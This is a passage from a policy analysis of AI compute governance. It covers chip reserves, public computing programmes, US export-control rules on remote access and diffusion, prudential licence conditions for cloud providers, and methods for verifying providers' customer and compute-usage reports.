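In 1984 Congress told larger cable companies to reserve 10% to 15% of their channels for independent programmers to lease. The cable companies set the prices, and very few programmers leased anything. Congress ordered a price cap in 1992, but use stayed low. Satellite broadcasters must reserve 4% of their channels for educational programmes, and may charge no more than half the direct cost. A reserve of AI chips would need a price rule. It would also need a quality rule, or providers would fill the reserve with their oldest chips.

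CoreWeave had just over 250,000 Nvidia chips at the end of 2024. A 5% reserve would have been 12,500 chips, or about 110 million chip-hours a year. At 80% utilization, users would get about 88 million hours, enough for roughly 1,750 projects of 50,000 hours each. A project of that size could run 64 chips for a month. But the reserve could not support a leading developer. If all 12,500 chips were H100s working together, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 230 days.

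At an illustrative cost of $2 per chip-hour, the reserve would cost CoreWeave $219 million a year. If users paid 75 cents an hour, they would cover about $66 million, leaving a gap of $153 million. CoreWeave lost $863 million in 2024, so it would have to recover the gap from other customers or the government. It had also promised most of its chips to customers under long contracts. A fair law would therefore apply the 5% reserve to newly installed chips and let the provider sell any reserved hours nobody had booked.

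Microsoft or Google could afford a reserve much more easily, which is a good reason for the public to pay for it directly.

### Public computing programmes

The United States, the EU and India already pay for computing that researchers and small firms could not otherwise afford.

| Programme | Chips | Who qualifies | Price to the user | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | roughly equal to 4,000 H100s in 2024, plus donated cloud credits | American researchers and teachers, and some small firms with federal grants | free | about 600 projects and 6,000 students by late 2025 |
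| EU AI factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025; the largest machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 | European researchers, start-ups and other companies | free to small firms for research and innovation | no comparable total |
| EU AI gigafactories | about 100,000 planned at each of up to five sites | companies and researchers | mostly commercial | none open in 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | about 38,000 by late 2025; 20,000 more announced in February 2026 | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | about ₹65 (75 cents) per chip-hour on average | 4,096 chips to one start-up, Sarvam AI |

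All of these programmes are small by the standards of the leading developers. Even if every one of India's 38,000 chips were as fast as an H100, together they would provide about 2% of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The American pilot, which began in January 2024, relies on existing federal supercomputers and corporate gifts. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. An official task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The EU's AI factories are public supercomputing centres with staff who help companies use them. They offer small awards of up to 5,000 chip-hours, medium awards of up to 50,000, and larger ones. The gigafactories would be joint ventures with private investors, and public funders would receive computing time in return for their money.

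India's scheme is the closest to reserved capacity at commercial providers. Private companies bid to list their chips on a government portal, and the government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. This gives India access to a large number of chips without building data centres, and because users pay part of the cost, they have a reason not to book more than they need.

The figures on use are poor because they count projects and students, which shows demand for the service but not whether the chips were in use or what anyone achieved with them. A licensing authority that imposed a reserve should at least require providers to publish the hours requested, granted and used.

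### Waste and capture

China provides the best evidence that subsidised computing can go to waste. Local governments encouraged companies to build hundreds of AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, often far from customers and without the right equipment. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. Those subsidies paid for construction, whereas India subsidises hours that someone has rented, so the public loses much less if demand fails to appear.

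Subsidised users may also resell their access. A start-up that received 1,000 chips at 75 cents per chip per hour when the market price was $3 could make $2,250 an hour by subletting them. The provider could detect this fairly easily from its records if it were willing to look.

Capture by a few favoured firms is harder to prevent. The Indian press reported in 2025 that Sarvam had received about ₹99 crore of the ₹111 crore (roughly $13 million) in chip subsidies granted by then. This may have been a reasonable choice, because training a large model takes thousands of chips at once, and no start-up would have had enough if they had been divided among a hundred. Sarvam produced a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. But a scheme that gives nearly 90% of its subsidy to one company is an industrial policy, and the government should defend it as one.

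A study of government research grants suggests that a reserve should start with many small awards and require evidence before granting large ones. In a 2017 paper, the economist Sabrina Howell compared American energy start-ups that narrowly won or missed such grants. She found that a first grant of up to $150,000 nearly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%, while the much larger second grants had little effect. The results may not carry over exactly to chip-hours, because money is more flexible.

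Providers can capture a programme too. The AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society warned in 2021 that the proposed American resource could channel public money to the big cloud companies. Students who use free credits also learn the donor's software, which they may go on to use at work. To limit this, the government could give researchers vouchers that any qualified provider must accept.

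### Whose need counts

People who call for fair access to chips may use different standards of fairness. Suppose a chipmaker has 10,000 spare chips after a customer cancels an order. Microsoft offers the highest price and wants all of them for a data centre in Texas. An American university wants 2,000 for medical research, and a Kenyan provider wants 3,000 because it has almost none.

If fairness means an equal opportunity to buy, Microsoft gets all the chips. Priority by need would put the Kenyan provider first. A public-benefit standard might favour the university, but someone would have to weigh its research against the Kenyan provider's plans. National priority, at least in the United States, would exclude the Kenyan provider but would not settle the choice between Microsoft and the university.

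Existing policies combine these standards. The GAIN AI Act would give Americans priority over buyers in countries of concern, then leave allocation among Americans to the market. The American research pilot and the Indian scheme judge applicants by need or public benefit, but mainly serve their own countries. Someone in a poor country with no programme of its own could meet every test of need and still be ineligible under all of these policies. Researchers at Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025.

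The GAIN AI Act would not directly put Kenya behind the United States, because Kenya is not a country of concern. Other American rules favour American companies abroad. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster note an exclusion for qualifying recipients with American headquarters. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The government's stated reason is the risk that chips will end up in China. That risk is serious, but the rules may still make it easier for Malaysians to rent chips from an American company than to own them.

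The GAIN and OVERWATCH bills would add to this advantage by letting "trusted" American companies send chips to most countries without the usual licences, if they kept at least half of their total computing power in the United States. A company with 100,000 identical chips could place at most 50,000 abroad.

Poorer countries can go short when a supplier's government puts its own people first, as happened with Covid vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme to share vaccines, relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the government held back exports, and COVAX received almost nothing from the institute until November. COVAX delivered fewer than 1 billion of the roughly 2 billion doses it had planned for that year. India had a strong claim to the doses because its own people were dying. A US government under pressure might also hold back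 chips for American AI companies, even though their claim is weaker.

Unlike vaccines, chips can serve users in other countries. A Kenyan hospital could run its models on a reserved machine in South Africa or Virginia if its connection were good enough and the law let it send patient data abroad. It would still depend on a foreign provider and that provider's government. Astronomers have long accepted a similar arrangement. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory, funded by American taxpayers, considers proposals from scientists of any nationality and awards telescope time mainly on merit. If a tenth of the CoreWeave reserve were open to researchers in poorer countries on the same basis, they would share 1,250 chips, or about 11 million chip-hours a year. Congress might accept this more readily than exporting the chips, because the provider would keep the machines and could cut off anyone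 who misused them.

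## Making access to advanced chips depend on a licence

A Malaysian company's data centre can't get Nvidia's best chips unless the US government licenses their export. US officials can therefore attach conditions to the licence and refuse further chips if the data centre breaks them. Heim and colleagues suggested using this kind of power to enforce prudential rules on compute providers.

The United States claims this power over many foreign products made with American technology, as well as over chips made in America. TSMC's factories in Taiwan, for example, use American software and machinery. A seller that wants to send controlled chips abroad applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, and names the buyer and the intended use. BIS can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. If the buyer later misbehaves, BIS can refuse the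 next application or put the buyer on the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

### Future chips and installed chips

Refusing new chips is a gentler sanction than withdrawing an operating licence, because the provider can keep running the chips it has. Suppose two providers have equal computing power, and one loses its supply of new chips while the other doubles its capacity every year. After two years the first has a quarter of its rival's capacity, but it hasn't had to disconnect any customers. However, the sanction would not stop a dangerous training run already in progress, and it would have little effect on a provider with no plans to expand.

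‘Sudden chill amid a boom’ (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, and six related companies. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The blacklisting restricted what exporters could send to the seven companies, but it did not stop them from running the machines they already had. Malaysia's government went further by telling data-centre operators not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The United States needed the local government to act against existing operations.

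BIS has also been reluctant to disturb installed chips. In May 2026 it confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules to stop using or servicing their chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

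### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies have been unable to import the most advanced American chips since 2022, so some rented computing power in Southeast Asia. BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to stop this. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, before public comment, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the government's terminology. The new term does not limit the rule to systems more capable than people.

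The rule has two main licensing requirements. Under the first, anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case.

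The second requirement is the destination licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt only if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Computing power is significant when it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. A provider can't avoid this threshold by dividing one customer's work among connected sites. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rented 300 Nvidia H100 chips at each of three linked sites, it would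 have about 4.7 million TPP at each site but 14.2 million in total, which is above the threshold.

The rule also covers later changes in how installed chips are used. A Malaysian operator might have bought 2,000 H100s legally in 2025 and rented 500 of them, or about 7.9 million TPP, to a Chinese company. If it now raised that to 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, it would need a licence even though the chips had not moved, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer.

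BIS is more lenient with existing services. A data centre that was providing significant computing power to such companies before the rule was published has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it carries on without one, it may "face future export restrictions", so the stated penalty is the loss of future chips. BIS also gives a 30-day allowance to some shipments that were already on their way.

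"Commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, do not count towards the first requirement, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent more than 758 H100s in Brazil to recommend products. Its provider would need a licence if the retailer used them to train a general-purpose model, so the provider would have to know what the chips were being used for.

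Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries indirectly own or control them. These identity checks are the part of the rule closest to the role Heim and colleagues imagined for providers.

### How many chips cross the line

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

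989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, but each operation has half as many bits, so the result is the same. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 chips cross the threshold.

Nvidia's specification for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, lists 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips some calculations. The export rules don't count the shortcut, so the figure they use is half as large, at 360,000 trillion for the rack and 5,000 trillion for each chip. Each chip's TPP is therefore 5,000 × 8, or 40,000, and 300 chips reach exactly 12 million. A customer renting full racks could rent at most four, which total about 11.5 million TPP.

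| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| A chip just below the 21,000 limit in the January 2026 rule on exports to China | just under 21,000 | about 572 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, in a GB200 NVL72 rack | 40,000 | 301 |

The middle row is a useful comparison because BIS (2026) says it will consider exports to China itself of chips below that limit, such as the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X.

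The BIS threshold is low compared with the largest training runs. At 40% utilization, the 758 H100s needed to reach it would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A licence for providers able to complete such a run in 90 days would start at about 32,000 H100s, or roughly 500 million TPP, more than 40 times the BIS threshold. The lower threshold makes sense for an agency worried about espionage and weapons research, which may need much less computing power than training a leading model. But as chips get faster, fewer of them are needed to reach a fixed TPP threshold. If one chip were three times as fast as a Blackwell, about 100 would reach it.

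### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had a more ambitious plan, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, published five days before President Trump took office in January 2025, would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. It would also have controlled the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

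Countries fell into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could get chips fairly freely. Arms-embargoed countries such as China could get almost none. For most of the countries in between, sales to companies without special authorisation would have been capped at 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

A data-centre operator could apply for one of two authorisations to avoid the country caps. Both built on an October 2024 programme, described in BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), that let BIS approve an operator in advance so that its suppliers did not have to apply for a licence for each shipment.

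- A *universal* authorisation would have let a company based in the United States or an allied country build in most of the world. It would have had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in that group of countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.
- A *national* authorisation would have let a company from most other countries build in one named country, up to a limit that rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

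For example, an American provider with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries combined. It could have placed at most 70,000 in India.

Authorised companies also had to meet security standards and report regularly to BIS. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving advanced chips to companies and countries that accepted safety and security measures. Some buyers in allied countries would have had to sign a certificate promising not to transfer the chips outside the group, even by renting out access to them, according to JD Supra. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first chip left.

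No other American rule has come as close to making a provider's chip supply depend on how it runs its business. But exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The chip industry was relieved. Its trade association, SIA (2025), had complained that officials wrote the rule without formally consulting companies, and that it would affect far more than the most dangerous uses of AI.

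### What a prudential condition would add

Under both rules, a company's access to chips depends on where it is based, who its customers are and whether the chips might end up in China, not on whether it is honest about an American customer. Amazon can own a seventh of Anthropic, check Anthropic's training runs and charge Anthropic's competitors double without affecting its right to chips. Even the Diffusion Rule's security standards were meant to stop theft and diversion, not to make a provider's reports more reliable.

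Still, BIS has attached some conditions on conduct to chip exports. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter that wants to sell H200s to China must describe how its customer will prevent unauthorised remote use, and must list any intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A government could use the same method for prudential duties. With illustrative figures, a condition might read:

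1. This condition applies to any company that, together with companies under the same ownership, operates advanced AI chips with more than 500 million TPP in total.
2. The company may not own more than 5% of an AI developer whose training runs it must check. Loans to the developer count towards this limit.
3. If one developer provides more than 30% of the company's AI revenue, an examiner chosen by the regulator must review the company's reports on that developer.
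4. The company must record every request for chips, including those from its own teams, and offer the same price for the same chips and length of commitment unless it can show a difference in cost.
5. If the company breaks these terms, the regulator may refuse it further chips after giving reasons and hearing its reply. The company may keep using installed chips to serve existing customers.

The regulator would also need to require a certificate from the provider, because the exporter holds the licence. Nvidia can't promise that Oracle will treat its customers fairly, but it can refuse to ship chips until Oracle signs a certificate promising to do so.

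Adding this condition to current BIS licences would apply it to the wrong companies. American providers need no licence for chips in Virginia, and the November rule exempts them from the destination licence in Malaysia. The condition would therefore leave out Amazon, Google and Microsoft and mostly bind Malaysian or Brazilian companies, few of which own much of a leading AI developer.

### Whether existing law reaches American providers

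According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), BIS made the November rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and relied on the same law to skip advance public comment. The Act covers exports, shipments between foreign countries, and changes in an item's user or use within a foreign country, but not sales within the United States.

Even the power over foreign data centres is less settled than the rule suggests. BIS said in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The November rule avoids directly contradicting this by requiring a licence for the chips rather than the cloud service. Morrison Foerster consider some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals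 contestable. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which deals directly with cloud access, evidently because it thought a clearer law would help (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026).

BIS could impose prudential duties indirectly. It could end the exemption for American companies in the five countries, then license chips for Microsoft's Malaysian data centres only if Microsoft accepted those duties everywhere, including at home. Microsoft might agree if it badly wanted to expand in Malaysia, or it might build elsewhere. The condition would also be hard to justify under the Act, because the Act lets the government restrict exports for national security and foreign policy, and a rule about Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is only loosely connected to a chip shipment to Johor.

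The Defense Production Act of 1950 does apply inside the United States, and lets the president require companies to put certain orders first and allocate scarce materials for national defence. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without significantly disrupting that market. In an emergency, the Act could justify supplying chips to a military project before supplying Meta, but it would be a weak basis for permanent rules on who may own shares in an AI developer. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of agencies that find sweeping economic powers in old laws, and held in 2022 that a decision of such importance needs clear authorisation from Congress.

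Congress would probably have to pass a new law, which it could model on nuclear regulation. An American company that transfers radioactive material must first verify that the recipient has a licence for that type, form and quantity. A chip law could likewise forbid anyone to deliver more than a set amount of computing power to an unlicensed provider. The seller would only have to check the licence, and a regulator would decide whether to grant it. This would combine the two kinds of licence, because a provider would need an operating licence to buy chips. Congress could then specify that a minor breach stops new deliveries and that only a very serious one affects machines already running.

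### A club of countries

When the United States imposes a rule alone, other countries are asked to accept conditions they had no part in writing. Governments could instead form a club, agree on common standards and give members easier access to chips. O'Keefe proposed such an arrangement in his 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*. Members would regulate the most advanced AI, share its benefits with one another and use their control over chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international body could certify whether countries enforce agreed standards, and that members could refuse to export chips to countries that failed certification.

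American banking law already uses a version of this. Since 1991, a foreign bank that wants to open a branch in the United States has generally had to show that a regulator in its home country supervises the whole banking group. The Federal Reserve can then assess that regulator instead of inspecting every office in Frankfurt or Tokyo. For chips, BIS could accept a provider with a British licence if Britain checked the provider's finances, ownership and treatment of customers as carefully as an American regulator would.

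Countries would join only if membership was worth more than it cost. Suppose a country's data centres earn $2 billion a year, and losing easy access to American chips would halve that. Staying out would cost $1 billion, so the country would join if membership only required prudential supervision costing $100 million a year. If members also had to turn away Chinese customers worth $1.2 billion, joining would cost $1.3 billion and the country would stay out. A club with both aims could therefore fail because it excluded Chinese customers, even if every country accepted the prudential standards.

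Malaysia faces a choice of this kind and would hate to lose either American or Chinese investment. According to Mustaffa, about 60 billion ringgit of the investments it approved in the first nine months of 2026 came from the United States and 38 billion from China.

The Diffusion Rule had some features of a club. A country outside the group of close allies could double its chip cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy. But American officials chose the members and could change the terms. Singapore has reason to be wary of that. In December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led agreement on secure AI supply chains, and less than a year later BIS listed it as a country with a high risk of diversion. A club would need a published membership test and some protection against sudden expulsion before governments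 could sensibly rely on it.

### Would providers move elsewhere?

Companies can avoid a rule that depends on where the machines are by renting chips elsewhere, as Chinese companies did in Malaysia. An American operating licence could have the same weakness. Training a model does not require the machines to be nearby, so a developer that disliked its provider's reports to the government could rent chips in Canada.

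A condition attached to the chips is harder to escape, because it can apply in any country. Under the remote-access part of the November rule, a provider that moves from Johor to Nairobi still needs a licence to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, as long as it uses chips under American control. The part about the five countries is easier to avoid. A Malaysian company could build in the Philippines, which isn't on the list, although the Commerce Secretary can add countries.

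Early evidence from Malaysia suggests that investors have become more careful but have not pulled out. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers, or no clear way to comply, could struggle to get funding. A week after the rule took effect, an anonymous person who had managed a data-centre project guessed that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The same person said that operators had reserved more electricity than they needed in order to lock in the price, so some of that capacity may never have been likely to be built.

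Prudential duties should cause less relocation than a ban on Chinese customers, because providers would lose much less business. The exception is a provider with a very valuable stake in a developer. Amazon, for example, would try hard to avoid the rule if it had to sell $145 billion of Anthropic shares to keep its chip supply. But moving abroad would hardly help if the chip seller had to check for the same licence before delivering to any country.

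Customers can move too. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) includes an analysis by Tim Fist, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*. Fist noted that foreign cloud services can often replace American ones, in which case it may be better to keep a customer and monitor what it does. This is a good argument against cutting off small customers on weak evidence. It is less persuasive for a developer that needs 30,000 of the newest chips, because few foreign providers have that many to spare.

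#### Chinese chips

A provider that can buy chips from Huawei has less need for American permission. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which became widely available in China in 2025, performs roughly four-fifths as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, though its software is less mature. The main limit has been quantity. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. CoreWeave alone had more Nvidia chips than that at the end of 2024, and Chinese customers wanted most of Huawei's output.

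Output has probably grown since, and every new condition on American chips makes Chinese ones more attractive. A Malaysian provider might accept an outside examiner in return for Nvidia chips in 2026 but refuse in 2030 if Huawei then offers chips that are nearly as good without requiring an examiner. This objection is serious for any system meant to last decades, but it is much weaker for the large American providers, which are unlikely to fill their data centres with Huawei chips whatever the rules are.

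### Resentment and political discretion

Governments in Southeast Asia have cooperated with the November rule while objecting to parts of it. Two days after the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries said they "do not condone" companies using Singapore to get round other countries' laws, and began asking local businesses how the rule would affect them.

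*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that by December Johari was asking the United States to name the companies that import Nvidia chips into Malaysia, because his officials could not enforce the controls without the names. The request is reasonable, because BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Malaysia could face these penalties for failing to find companies that the US government may be able to identify from exporters' records.

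On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would let the United States decide where American companies may send the chips they make in Malaysia, but would not accept similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was talking about chip production and investment, not rented computing power, but a government with this position would probably not let American officials decide how a Malaysian provider treats its Malaysian customers. European governments were also unhappy in January 2025, when the Diffusion Rule put some members of the European Union, such as Poland, in a lower group than others.

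The other worry is that officials will use chip licences for whatever they want at the time. In its press release, BIS (2026) stated that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. A prudential condition would achieve little if providers could pay to avoid it in a similar way.

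A refused applicant also has little protection. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary law under which American courts review government agencies. There are good reasons to limit appeals when a decision is based on secret intelligence about smuggling, but almost none when the question is whether a provider earns too much from one customer. A provider that fears losing its chips for political reasons might also tell officials what they want to hear about an unpopular AI developer. A law on prudential conditions should therefore give the decision to an independent regulator, with written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal.

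### Providers that design their own chips

The threat to withhold chips is weaker against Google and Amazon, which design their own. If Google broke a prudential rule and the government told Nvidia to stop selling to it, Google would lose some business from customers who want Nvidia chips, but it could keep training Gemini and serving Anthropic with TPUs. Under the same sanction, CoreWeave would have no new chips to rent out. The sanction would hurt CoreWeave far more than Google, which owns a large stake in Anthropic and competes with it.

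But Google and Amazon still depend on TSMC, and BIS already uses chip factories as a checkpoint. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how factories and packaging companies should investigate the chips they handle. They must presume that certain advanced chips are subject to the strictest controls unless the designer is on an approved list or they can show otherwise. The November rule gives designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome this presumption. BIS introduced these checks mainly to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through intermediaries, and the checks don't restrict Google's deliveries to its American data centres.

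Congress could extend its delivery rule to factories, so that TSMC would have to check a provider's licence before delivering finished TPUs. In one respect, TSMC would be a better enforcer than Nvidia, because it does not rent out AI chips and has no known large stake in a compute provider. If TSMC resisted, the United States would need Taiwan's help, and Taiwan might reasonably object to punishing one of its most important customers over a dispute about shareholdings in California.

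Google would also have months to prepare, because a TPU takes several months to manufacture and package. If it expected a suspension, it could order early and stockpile chips. A two-year supply would let it ignore a one-year suspension. The law could count undelivered and stored chips towards a provider's total, but for a company this rich, a direct order enforced by a court would probably work faster than waiting for its chips to become obsolete.

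## How a supervisor could check what providers report

A regulator has to find out that a provider has broken a rule before it can refuse the provider new chips or take it to court. Much of the evidence would come from the provider's own reports. In a hypothetical case, a provider reports that a company called Northfield rented 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, used them to run finished models for its users, and paid the standard price. Any part of this could be false. Northfield might be a front for someone else, or it might have rented more chips, used them to train a new model, or received a secret discount. The provider could have been fooled, or it could be lying to protect a developer it partly owns.

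### Who the customer is

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* adapts the know-your-customer checks that banks use. The US government would set a threshold in total computing operations and revise it as training methods improved. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched the government's description of a high-risk customer. A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the government would encourage other countries to adopt similar rules. The scheme would hardly affect small customers, since a start-up with 30 H100s would need about 300 years to perform 10^26 operations.

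The Commerce Department proposed its own rule in January 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) covers foreign customers of every size. Before opening an account, an American provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity. The provider would also have to identify each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. It would have to keep the records for two years after the customer last used the account, and make sure that foreign resellers of its services did the same.

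This rule would do little to check the leading developers, because it stops applying once a provider establishes that a customer and its beneficial owners are American. The 25% ownership test also has a gap, because five foreign investors with 20% each would all fall below the threshold, and the provider would have to find out whether any of them controlled the company.

The department does not appear to have adopted the rule. Its duty to report foreign customers who train large models came from Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which has been revoked. Its identity checks also had a basis in an order President Trump signed in January 2021, so a later administration could revive them more easily. Since November 2026, export rules have required data centres to check whether their customers have Chinese owners, but not whether they are other kinds of front company.

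Tracing owners can be illegal. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm writing about a separate US export rule, warns that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may bar companies from obtaining the ownership data that American officials want.

Checks that rely only on documents can also fail. In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a company and obtained a licence for radioactive material in 28 days, because the nuclear regulator never visited the address. For the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, Heim and colleagues recommend deeper checks, such as commissioning intelligence reports on the customers' owners. A supervisor could repeat some of these checks, starting with the source of a customer's money. Even at $2 per chip per hour, Northfield's bill would be about $259 million, and a front company would find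 it hard to explain where it got the money.

### How much computing the customer used

Compute accounting estimates the number of operations with a short formula:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. To illustrate the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 order, Heim and colleagues gave the example of about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At an H100's peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the result is:

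60,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

That is well above the threshold. About 38,000 chips would have been enough, as would 60,000 chips for 57 days. A supervisor who looked only for customers with 60,000 chips would therefore miss some who could cross the threshold.

Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard for a customer to alter, though a dishonest provider could alter them. The chips' peak speed depends on the number format the customer uses in training. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. A provider that assumed 16-bit training could miss half of the operations.

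Utilisation leaves the most room for manipulation, as the results for Northfield's 60,000 chips show.

| Assumed utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 × 10^26 | no |
| 34% | 1.6 × 10^26 | yes |
| 50% | 2.3 × 10^26 | yes |
| 100%, the theoretical maximum | 4.6 × 10^26 | yes |

A provider that wanted to protect Northfield could claim 20%. The supervisor could prevent this by fixing the percentage in its rules or requiring measurements. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute, and a provider can measure traffic to and from their memory. Even an accurate total gives only an upper limit for any one training run, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs.

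A developer could also split one job among several providers. If Northfield rented 20,000 chips from each of three companies, each would count about 0.5 × 10^26 operations and have nothing to report. A supervisor that received all three figures could add them up without showing any provider its rivals' customer lists. But providers would have to report customers well below the threshold for developers, perhaps from 10^25 operations. They would also have to report how fast the customer was computing, since a developer might train for a month with one provider and take the partly trained model to the next.

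The 2023 order also required companies to report large clusters before anyone used them for a particular run. Owners had to disclose the existence and location of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had an internal network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Northfield's cluster, with about 60% of that computing speed, would have been too small to report, even though it could exceed 10^26 operations in two months. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring regular reports on clusters and training runs, but it had not adopted the requirement when Trump revoked the order. No federal duty to report clusters inside the United States appears to have replaced it. The reports that exporters now file under the November 2026 rule cover chips sent to American companies' sites in five foreign countries.

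### What the chips were doing

Northfield's provider reported that the chips were running finished models. A supervisor could check that report against network traffic, power use and billing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. About once a second they finish a round of calculation, pause to exchange results and start again. This produces heavy traffic inside the cluster and little to the internet, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes such runs as drawing close to full power for days or months. A service that answers users' questions has busy and quiet hours and sends its answers over the internet. The bill could also suggest training, because few customers other than developers reserve tens of thousands of closely linked chips for three months.

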